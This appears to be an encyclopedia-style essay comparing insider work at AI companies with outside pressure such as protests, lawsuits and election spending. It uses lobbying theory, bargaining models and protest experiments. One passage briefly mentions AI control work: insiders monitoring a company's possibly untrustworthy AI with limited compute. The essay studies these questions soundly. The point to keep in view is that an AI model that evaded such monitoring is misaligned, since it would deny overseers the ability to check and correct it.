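# Inside-game and outside-game strategies for influencing AI development

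## What working inside and pressing from outside mean

The inside game and the outside game are two ways to try to change how companies and governments develop artificial intelligence. Playing the inside game means seeking influence from a position in an institution or through its trusted private channels. Examples include a safety researcher at an AI company and an independent expert whom a minister's staff call for advice. Playing the outside game means using public, legal, commercial or electoral pressure to make it harder for an institution to refuse, through protests, lawsuits, boycotts and campaign spending. The targets are mostly governments and the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who agree that these models could do catastrophic harm often disagree sharply about which game to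 devote a career or a donation to.

Political scientists distinguished inside from outside lobbying before the AI debate began. Tresch's encyclopedia entry *Outside Lobbying* defines inside lobbying as influencing policymakers through direct interaction, such as advisory boards, consultations or personal contacts. Outside lobbying influences them indirectly, by mobilising public opinion. Earlier scholars explained such public appeals mainly by a group's internal needs, such as recruiting members. Kollman's book (1998), also called *Outside Lobbying*, gave more weight to groups' wish to show politicians that an issue has popular support.

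Activists define the two games slightly differently. Chloe Cockburn, who recommended criminal justice grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, sets out their version in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropists Must Invest in an Ecology of Change*. Her outside game consists of mass mobilisation, which uses crowds to shift public opinion, and structure organising, which builds a membership (such as a union or tenants' association) to press particular demands. Her inside game includes officials, lobbyists and litigators, because they rely on expert knowledge and closeness to power. But a lawsuit to stop an AI company from training a model counts as outside game on the definition above, because it works by making refusal expensive, however expert the lawyers are.

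### Five distinctions

Arguments about whether "outside pressure works" tend to run together five things that can vary separately.

The first is position, meaning whether the person works for the institution. Employment brings access to models and plans, a hearing from the leadership and perhaps a say in decisions. It also brings a salary, shares, confidentiality agreements and friends in the office. A partial insider, such as an evaluator placed in a company, has some of an employee's access without being an employee, and may not have the other things that come with employment.

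A campaigner can target a company, the executive branch, a legislature or the public. That choice is separate from whether the campaigner works inside or outside an institution, and "inside" is unclear unless the institution is named. A White House adviser, for example, works inside the government but outside OpenAI.

An action's visibility, its tone and the size of its demand are separate matters. A private memo can be furious, and demands can range from one extra test before release to a halt in all frontier training. Large demands are often also meant to move the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without losing standing. Cockburn credits mass mobilisation with this effect and calls it changing the weather. But a soft-spoken professor can also ask for a global moratorium, and a crowd may block a road to ask for home insulation. An experiment on road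 blockades therefore tests a tactic and provides little evidence about how large a demand a movement should make.

Three hard cases show how the distinctions come apart.

| Case | Position | Target | Visibility | Tone | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign group briefs a member of parliament | Outsider | Legislature | Private | Polite in the room, often harsh elsewhere | Often large |
| An employee signs an open letter | Insider at a company | Government or employer | Public | Varies by signer | Often large |
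| An evaluator works with staff-like access | Partial insider | Company | Private, then partly public | Professional | Usually small and specific |

ControlAI, a campaign group set up in 2023, comes close to the first case. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, places it nearer the inside game because it holds no demonstrations and has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk. ControlAI also once hired a blimp to fly over an AI summit, and it criticises the established AI safety organisations at length. A private briefing relies on trust and argument, so it is inside game even when the campaigner works for neither Parliament nor an AI company. If the campaigner tells an MP that her constituents will hear how she votes, the meeting becomes outside game.

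The open letter is harder to classify. In July 2026, more than 1,300 leaders and researchers at AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers were insiders at their companies, but they were publicly addressing a government, so the letter was outside game towards Washington. It is less clear whether it was inside or outside game towards their employers. Signatures from junior staff can make their concerns harder for a company to ignore, but much of that pressure disappears once the chief executive has also signed.

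Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, gives external evaluators a role of this kind. They receive the company's risk reports with almost nothing blacked out and publish their opinion of them. They must keep confidential details secret, and they may have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They therefore have some of the information an employee has but do not receive an employee's pay. Their private comments belong to the inside game, while the prospect of a bad published review is outside pressure. The company still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises a full review when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. In other cases, the Trust can request a review of all or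 part of a report, though that review may stay private.

### Who decides, and where government can step in

A company commits staff and computing power to a training run, and later trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks. Whether to proceed with that stage has become a separate decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any such frontier run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜 on these guidelines, describes the procedure. The training team makes a written case that the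 run is safe, another staff member writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines.

A company usually begins using a model itself before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages with different safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the leadership accepts or rejects them. A committee of the board oversees the result and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate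 restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has this power. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Trust normally learn of it afterwards, but their approval is required when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the same risk. These procedures can hold back a release. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Perhaps a dozen people at each company can stop a model, which is much of the reason to work near them. A protest on release day comes after most of the decisions have been made.

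An outsider who cannot reach a company's leaders may still reach a legislator, an official or a judge who can. Legislatures can impose duties that affect a company's internal procedures. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The executive branch can also make requests of a company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer. State bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models, and courts can order a company to stop.

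### From experts to protesters and election money

For most of its history, the AI safety field relied on researchers who took jobs at AI companies and policy specialists who advised governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with results that include testing and transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and in the EU's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump's administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

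Protest groups had formed in the meantime. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI that year to campaign for one. Two activists started Stop AI in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them take illegal direct action. The split raised the old question of whether a social movement's more radical faction helps or hurts its moderates, an influence known as the radical flank effect. The writer Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement would end up pushing misguided proposals and muddy the policy debate, while researchers at Social Change Lab thought that popular pressure might be needed to make companies and governments as cautious as the public wants.

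Large-scale election money came from the other side. In August 2025 a network of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million, a budget no protest group could match. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it aimed to elect supporters of a "pro-AI agenda" and defeat their opponents. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *Lobbying, inside and out*, a theoretical study of interest groups, counts contributions to decision-makers as inside lobbying and advertising to voters as outside lobbying. By that test, some of the industry's best-connected insiders had taken up the outside game.

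The main kinds of actor in late 2026 were:

- **Safety staff** at frontier AI companies, who test models and write the arguments that leaders review.
- **Company leaders and boards**, who can approve, delay or veto.
- **Partial insiders**, chiefly outside evaluators and reviewers with some staff access.
- **Officials and state evaluators**, who advise ministers, test models and negotiate with companies.
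- **Legislators**, who can turn a voluntary practice into a duty.
- **Think tanks and expert advocates**, who supply drafts, evidence and private advice.
- **Funders**, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which pays for much of the field.
- **Campaign groups**, from ControlAI, which courts legislators, to PauseAI, which protests within the law, and Stop AI, which has practised civil disobedience.
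- **Litigants and legal campaigners**, who contest what companies build and how they are governed.
- **Super PACs**, which spend to elect or defeat candidates over AI.
- **Local opponents of data centres**, who often care more about water and power than about catastrophe.

### A ladder of outcomes

All of these people report successes, and the successes are of very different kinds. It helps to put them on a ladder:

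1. **Access:** someone with power takes the meeting or shares the information.
2. **Attention:** the issue gets press coverage, public concern or time on a leader's agenda.
3. **Promise or law:** an institution commits itself, or a legislature commits it.
4. **Changed behaviour:** a company trains, tests, secures or releases models differently.
5. **Lower risk:** serious harm becomes less likely than it would otherwise have been.

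Only the top rung matters for its own sake, but the lower ones are far easier to count, so most claims of success concern them. Each step up can fail for its own reasons. Safety staff with excellent access can still lose the argument. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can reject the recommendations of its safety advisory group. Attention, too, often changes nothing. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) reviewed articles published between 2000 and 2020 in 68 political science and sociology journals and found that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy influenced policy, though it also found it hard to say how plausible that result is.

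Promises can lapse or turn out to mean little. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to bringing its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The version in force since February 2026 keeps the most ambitious measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the frontier companies had all settled on the mild word "pacing", and that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or paused some work but neither was stopping.

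The last step, from changed behaviour to a safer world, is the hardest to check. OpenAI did change its behaviour during its summer pause. It isolated its research systems more strictly and added monitoring that used roughly a fifth of the computing power being monitored. Whether this made the world safer depends on what the models would otherwise have done and on what competitors did in the meantime. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This argument suits a company that wants to keep building, but it isn't obviously wrong. Critics also worry about safetywashing, which means using safety work or language to improve a company's image without lowering risk. A campaign can then win a promise, and even a new safety team, without reducing the danger.

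The chance of success also shrinks with each step. Suppose a campaign with wide press coverage has a one in five chance of producing a law, the law has an even chance of changing what companies do, and that change has an even chance of reducing risk. Coverage then leads to lower risk by this route one time in twenty. These numbers are invented, but the real probabilities would have to be very high at every step for wide press coverage, or a standing invitation to a company's offices, to be good evidence that risk had fallen.

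## When each approach should work in theory, and when they help each other

Similar guesswork goes into a single career choice. Suppose a frontier AI company offers a job to a researcher who worries about catastrophe. Whether the world is safer if she accepts depends on what she would do there, what the next candidate would have done in her place, and what she would otherwise have worked on. The net effect, V, is then

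V = (s₁ − s₀) − (a₁ − a₀) − o

In this formula, s is the risk that the jobholder's safety work removes, and a is the risk that the jobholder adds by speeding up AI development. The 1 marks the researcher, and the 0 marks her likely replacement. The last term, o, is the good she would do by working elsewhere. The numbers below are invented, and one unit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

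| Situation | s₁ | s₀ | a₁ | a₀ | o | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Her replacement is nearly as good at safety | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Her work speeds up development more than she expected | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| She has a better option elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Without her the post stays empty | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | +4 |
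| Engineer who makes models more capable | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 2 | −3.5 |
| The same engineer, whose post would otherwise stay empty | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 | −13 |

A modest error in any one term can change the researcher's answer from yes to no. She can get some idea of o by looking for other offers. But she can't know who the company would have hired instead, so s₀ is mostly a guess, and people who have studied the matter for years disagree even about whether a is positive or negative.

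80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, explains that faster AI progress leaves less time for safety work. But if developers hold back now while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress may come in a more dangerous rush later. A lead for an unusually careful company might also reduce risk. Safety research itself can speed up AI progress. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also better products.

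The guide's recommendation is "it's complicated". In favour, it says that safety researchers inside a company get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues, and that a careful company can set an example. It credits Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy with influencing OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Against, it says that the main effect of most jobs at these companies, including sales and communications, is to hasten powerful AI, and it advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they have great trust in the leadership. It also warns that colleagues and pay may change an employee's mind for bad reasons. (Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, as the guide discloses.)

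Some applicants reason that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because someone else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument fairly weak. A company probably picks the candidate who will do the work better, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce, so an extra worker probably means more work gets done. And a person who believes that a job does harm has an ordinary moral reason to refuse it, even if someone else would take it. To be consistent, an applicant who assumes she is hard to replace when she estimates the good she would do has to assume the same when she estimates the harm. The last three rows of the table show that scarcity makes the safety job look better and the engineering job look far worse.

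### The view that nobody should take these jobs

Some people in AI safety think that nobody should take a job that speeds up AI while no company knows how to make superhuman AI safe. Some extend this to safety jobs, arguing that most safety work inside a company either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to carry on, which would make s₁ near zero or negative. They doubt that a new employee can steer a company against its commercial interests, and they think policy work and independent research need people more, which makes o large.

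In this form, the argument depends on the size of the terms, which defenders of these jobs dispute. They say that if a company has even a modest chance of building safe superhuman AI, a researcher who raises that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point does enormously valuable work. They add that a company with no safety researchers may have nobody to apply what outsiders discover. Their opponents reply that the same researcher may also shorten the time available to everybody else. Other people refuse on principle to help build something so dangerous, so V does not settle the question for them.

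Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) explains why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at ten percent or more, and wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company, Anthropic included, to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he did not base his decision on that. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but her own work may push in the other direction.

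One commenter replied that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. In terms of the formula, the commenter was claiming that Carlsmith's o was very large. Carlsmith himself said that if he left, the most likely reason would be a better opportunity elsewhere. He was also wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at heavy cost to its business. This seriously limits what an insider can hope for, and it raises the question of what could make a company accept such a cost.

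### Exit and voice

The threat to leave can give insiders influence. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, as customers do when they switch brands, or stay and complain. He called these exit and voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. But managers also pay more attention to complaints from someone who might leave.

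A researcher's threat to quit works only if her managers believe that she will leave if they refuse and stay if they agree, and if losing her would hurt them. Suppose that losing her would cost the company $5 million, and that her managers think a refusal makes her 40 percentage points more likely to leave. Refusing then has an expected cost of $2 million, so they should grant any request that costs less. If she would forfeit a fortune in shares by leaving, they might think a refusal makes her only 5 points more likely to leave, and the expected cost falls to $250,000. This is a good reason to follow 80,000 Hours' advice to keep savings and friends outside the company and always be ready to quit.

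Safety researchers have some of this power. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and noted that Jan Leike had left OpenAI for much the same job at Anthropic. It concluded from a run of OpenAI resignations that top researchers will leave a company they think is on a dangerous path. But staff can use the threat of leaving for any purpose. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in autumn 2023, employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he did.

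An employee who carries out her threat to resign loses her access and can't make the threat again, and colleagues who shared her worries lose an ally. Managers who found her a nuisance may be relieved. Until May 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it, which removed much of the public damage that a resignation could do. But staying can also make a dissenter easy to ignore. Hirschman pointed to the officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed on as its in-house dissenters. Their colleagues could predict their objections and discount them, since they had given up the threat to resign.

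Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, favoured staying, at least at companies with very few safety staff. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to control untrustworthy AI systems. By his account, most people who had left AI companies over insufficient caution did so because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not criticised their employers directly. A commenter disagreed, counting about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A quiet departure puts little pressure on the company beyond the cost of hiring a replacement.

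### How pressure from both sides adds up

Campaigners make a similar kind of threat from outside. Suppose a company cares only about its own costs, and campaigners want it to adopt a safety measure of cost c. It should adopt the measure when

c ≤ (p_refuse − p_adopt) × L

L is the loss that a campaign can inflict on a company through lost customers, legal bills, delays or new regulation. The company suffers that loss with probability p_refuse if it refuses and p_adopt if it agrees. Agreeing lowers the chance of the loss, so the gap between the two probabilities matters as much as the size of L.

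An outside campaign and safety engineers inside a company can each fail alone. Suppose a measure would cost the company $30 million and a campaign could cost it $100 million. The company expects a 30 percent chance of that loss if it refuses the measure and 10 percent if it agrees. Agreeing reduces its expected loss by 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, which is less than the measure costs, so it refuses. If there is no campaign, but capable safety engineers inside the company find a way to do the same thing for $15 million, the company still refuses because it gains nothing by spending the money.

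When both groups act, the company faces a cost of $15 million and a benefit of $20 million, so it adopts the measure. Each group could truthfully say that the company would not have done so without them. That makes it hard to divide the credit, and a funder who studied either group by itself would find that it had achieved nothing.

Suppose instead that the engineers have done their work, but the critics attack just as hard after the company agrees. Both probabilities are now 30 percent, so the gap between them is zero and the company refuses. A bigger campaign does not help, because agreeing would gain the company nothing even if L were a billion dollars.

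The model leaves out a good deal. Some managers want the measure for its own sake, which lowers c from the start. Besides lowering c, insiders can make the campaign more dangerous to the company, for example by telling a regulator that it skipped a test. But an employee may be able to do this only once, and companies tend to keep their most sensitive information among senior staff.

Insiders can also weaken the pressure. Suppose the company's respected safety team reassures the public, so that the chance of a loss after a refusal falls from 30 percent to 20. Agreeing is now worth only $10 million, so the company turns down even the $15 million version that its engineers made possible. This is one way safetywashing could work without anyone intending it.

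People disagree about how far insiders can lower c. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagined a careless company in a hurry, where ten employees with little political capital take seriously the risk that its AI might turn against it. The company will undo any measure that gets in other people's way or takes many resources, perhaps more than 3 percent of its computing power. He thought the ten could still reduce the risk substantially.

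Commenters were much less hopeful. One, drawing on his experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. He granted that the ten could check records of the company's own AI use after the fact, but guessed that they would get closer to 0.3 percent of the computing power. Others expected the company to keep the ten away from the teams doing risky work, or to stop hiring people like them. If the commenters are right, useful measures at such a company will nearly always have a substantial c, and the ten will need outside help.

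### What happens after a company gives in

Economists have worked out a fuller version of this bargain. Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism And Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled a campaign as a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The firm concedes when

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

where π(x_D) is its profit if it meets the demand, π(x_0) is its profit if it carries on as before, r is the reward and h the harm. Moving the terms around gives π(x_0) − π(x_D) ≤ r + h. The left-hand side is the cost of the measure, c. The harm h matches (p_refuse − p_adopt) × L when the activist always carries out the threat after a refusal and never attacks after a concession. The reward, such as a public endorsement, is an extra that the simpler model lacks.

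In this model, activists prefer a target that is likely to give way, and they treat it more harshly. If harm and reward cost the same to deliver, the best campaign threatens as much harm as it offers reward when the firm has a 50 percent chance of responding, and four times as much when the chance is 80 percent. Firms that start with better practices also face higher demands. For AI, this suggests that the company that seems most conscientious will attract the most pressure, whether or not it is the most dangerous, and that every company has a reason to seem less likely to give way than it is.

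A firm that improves before anyone asks may not avoid all this, because the activist may treat the improvement as the new starting point and demand more. A firm that expects this has less reason to improve, which economists call a hold-up problem. Baron and Diermeier found ways around it. An activist who runs many campaigns can build a reputation for keeping promises. And when activists can choose among several firms, each firm has a reason to stay ahead of the others, because the activists may then target another firm. An activist who can make further demands after winning, and has no way to promise not to, should expect firms to fight.

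People who want to halt frontier AI altogether will find it hard to promise a company that they'll stop pressuring it in return for concessions. PauseAI can end a campaign about one broken testing commitment, but it can't promise to be satisfied with a well-tested frontier model, because it wants nobody to build the next one. An executive who understands this may decide that small concessions to PauseAI would achieve very little. She might gain more by dealing with a group that has limited demands.

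### Radical flanks

That is when radicals might help moderates. A radical flank effect is positive when the presence of a more radical faction gets the moderates more support or bigger concessions than they would have got alone, and negative when it leaves them with less. Scholars have proposed several ways each could happen.

Radicals may help moderates in three ways. A company may deal with moderates to protect itself from radicals, moderates may look more reasonable by comparison, and a disruptive group may draw attention to an issue that quieter people then explain. Radicals may also hurt moderates. The public may not tell the factions apart and may blame both for disruption such as a blocked road. Opponents may use the radicals as an excuse to shut moderates out, and moderates may have to spend their time disowning people they partly agree with. In the bargaining model, radicals help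 by raising p_refuse but hurt when they also raise p_adopt, because moderates then have no protection to offer.

Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, give the example of Staples, an American office supply chain. Staples had stopped buying from a paper company accused of deforestation in Indonesia, and resumed after the company pledged to protect forests. Greenpeace agreed to help Staples monitor the pledge, while the Rainforest Action Network kept protesting at its shops. Those protests made Greenpeace a more attractive partner. Greenpeace is not generally known as a moderate group, so the example shows that "moderate" and "radical" describe a group's position relative to others in a particular dispute.

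They also had online participants play a game about internet privacy in which two advertising firms competed for the endorsement of a cooperative privacy group. A confrontational group then threatened a damaging hacking campaign against whichever firm lost. The more harm the confrontational group could do, the more privacy protection the firms offered the cooperative group. Participants playing the cooperative group gave some of their own resources to the confrontational group, and gave more when they cared about what both groups achieved together.

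The players' impressions of the groups made little difference, which favours the bargaining explanation over the idea that moderates simply look nicer by contrast. But the game's rules guaranteed that an endorsement would protect the firm, and no cooperative group can guarantee that outside a game. Baron, Neale and Rao also meant the experiment to measure how people play, not to test the theory. Other researchers have separately tested whether real audiences reward or punish moderates, using survey experiments on protest movements.

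The theory requires the two groups to leave the company better off if it complies than if it refuses, but they don't have to plan together or even like each other. A funder who supports both therefore has reason to ask whether the radicals will ease off, or at least move on to a rival company, when the moderates win a concession.

### Does moderation help people think clearly?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that both groups know what to ask for. Shlegeris's *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) argues that moderates are better placed to find out. By moderates he means people like himself who seek safety measures that would burden AI companies little, and by radicals he means people who seek restrictions that would burden them heavily, such as PauseAI. He accepts the common criticism that moderates grow too friendly with the companies. But he spends his days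 trying to persuade company staff who know a great deal about AI and notice when he is bluffing. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and have less time, so they learn to be catchy and confident. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them, which makes it harder for a company to mislead him about its intentions.

Shlegeris cautions that none of this shows that the moderates' strategy is right, and he is glad that some people do radical work. He works outside the companies and thinks that working inside them poses substantial risks to employees' judgement. He also admits that he blurred having moderate aims with talking to company staff. Nearly all the benefits he describes come from the conversations, so a radical who regularly argued with well-informed opponents would get many of them too.

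Activists likewise replied that thoughtful radicals do study the companies, and that PauseAI had considered how Google DeepMind's staff would feel when it planned a campaign over the company's testing promises. They conceded that it is hard to have frank two-way conversations with those staff. Other critics thought Shlegeris had underrated the effect of friendship. The better you know people, the harder it is to believe their work is doing harm, which may be the most basic cause of capture. A well-informed audience may also be the wrong one if big changes inside a company depend more on coalitions than on technical detail.

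Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, attacked moderation itself. He cited work at Open Philanthropy around 2021, including a forecast that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050 and a report by Carlsmith that estimated the risk at 5 percent. He thought people held such beliefs because they sounded reasonable in their social circle. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast implied, which partly supports his complaint, but he misdescribed one of Carlsmith's estimates and accepted a correction. Another commenter objected that hindsight makes hard questions look easy, and that only predictions made in advance should count. A third observed that moderate beliefs differ from moderate strategies. Carlsmith, for example, went to work at an AI company while believing catastrophe was much more likely than he once had.

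Working quietly with powerful people doesn't avoid a public reaction either. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who was then working at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is unusually inclined to gather power by raising money, placing people in governments and companies, and favouring its own for jobs. Outsiders can't check its motives, he argued, so they look at who is gaining power and push back. In his view, the results include hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire funders and a movement to speed up open-source AI. He recommended doing more to inform the public and to keep power over AI from becoming too concentrated, since people are less likely to see such work as a grab for control.

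A later reviewer of Ngo's essay thought he had underestimated partisanship in American politics. Informing the public raises the salience of AI safety, meaning how much weight people give it compared with other issues, and the reviewer expected a salient issue to split Americans along party lines. Campaigners may need that salience to get a law passed, but gaining it may lose them one party's votes.

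## Controlled experiments and panel surveys on disruptive protest

Researchers can test directly whether disruptive protest puts people off. They write two versions of a news story about a protest, with the protesters behaving worse in one of them, and give each participant one version at random. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in opinion afterwards must come from the story. The findings depend heavily on which opinions the researchers ask about, since a reader can despise the protesters, keep the same view of their cause and come to like a milder group with that cause more. None of these studies is about AI. Most are about climate change, and others are about animals, abortion and Donald Trump.

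### Disliked protesters and damaged causes

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants were given stories about protests with more or less extreme tactics. In the extreme versions, activists blocked highways, vandalised property or stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. They judged the tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters. Even conservatives reacted this way to anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance of a clinic.

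In five of the six experiments, readers also supported the cause itself less. Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, reports a total sample of 3,399 and quotes Feinberg as saying that extreme anti-Trump protests made people more willing to support Trump. Activists don't seem to expect this. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes the same team's pilot survey of 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they thought it would win public support.

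*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people, compared reactions to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Extreme actions lowered support for the activist group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the losses grew as the actions became more extreme.

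Other researchers found that people disliked disruptive protesters, but detected no loss of support for the protesters' goals. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave Germans different accounts of climate activists blocking roads, some of which included vigilantes intervening against the activists. People disliked the roadblocks, but their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly, with or without the vigilantes. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from Nylund and colleagues, who compared a rally with a blockade that included spray-painting property. Their samples of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults were small enough that they could easily have missed a modest loss of support.

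University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt that used stories based on real news about a Danish motorway blockade and an interrupted snooker match in Britain. People who read an article were 10 to 19 percent more likely than a control group to name climate change as a major issue, but their general concern about the climate did not change. They also turned slightly against the activists' specific demands. For example, reading about the Danish blockade, which was a protest against new motorways, increased support for building them.

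A larger trial produced results more favourable to the activists. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results, written up with a colleague, for 100 articles picked at random from two years of mainstream British coverage. The trial compared 2,573 people who read one article with 649 who read none. The share naming the environment as a top national problem rose by 13 percent from a baseline of 13 percent (probably percentage points, since a sample this size could hardly detect the smaller relative increase). Average support for three environmental policies rose by 3 percent from 47, while the share calling themselves environmentalists fell by 5 percent from 54. Vandeweerdt and her colleague lean towards thinking the activism helped. Of twelve colleagues they polled, six agreed that the policy result mattered more,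 one chose the identity result and five thought it too uncertain to call.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Feinberg's team compared extreme protest with milder protest, while Vandeweerdt compared an article about disruption with no article at all. Feinberg's comparison suits a campaigner choosing between a blockade and a march, except that it guarantees the march an audience, which real marches often don't get. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted newspaper mentions of Just Stop Oil, a small British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences. In April 2023 its actions got more coverage than a climate march at least a hundred times the size of the group's largest protest.

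Berglund and his coauthors also distinguish between turning people against a protest's demand and turning them against the movement, which critics tend to conflate. They conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against Britain's net zero policies, but find its effect on support for the climate movement more ambiguous. That fits the experiments fairly well, since disruption reliably makes people dislike the protesters but only sometimes makes them like the policy less. Still, the French result is too large to dismiss, and campaigners who assume that disruption won't reduce support for their cause are taking a risk.

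### Does a radical faction help a moderate one?

Feinberg and Willer also worked on the first experiments to test the radical flank effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical demands and used either moderate or radical tactics, which made four versions. The second group was moderate and the same for everyone.

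In their climate experiment, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while the radical ones were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. The animal rights experiment had the same structure, with activists who doused meat lorries in blood and sometimes advocated violence.

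Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments without knowing of Simpson's results. They varied only tactics. Their British participants read about a fictional campaign against a university's cut in sustainable catering. In the two relevant versions, one student group protested peacefully, while the other either did the same or harassed passers-by and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Their American participants read about two groups opposing fracking in a Utah county. In the radical version, one group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house.

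The table compares support for the same moderate group when the other group was peaceful and when it was radical. The last column is the gain in support divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Experiment | Total sample | Other group peaceful | Other group radical | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 5.01 out of 7 | 5.25 out of 7 | 0.14 |
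| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 69.3 out of 100 | 73.2 out of 100 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK catering | 485 | 3.36 out of 7 | 4.12 out of 7 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, US fracking | 455 | 3.56 out of 7 | 3.83 out of 7 | 0.16 (not significant) |

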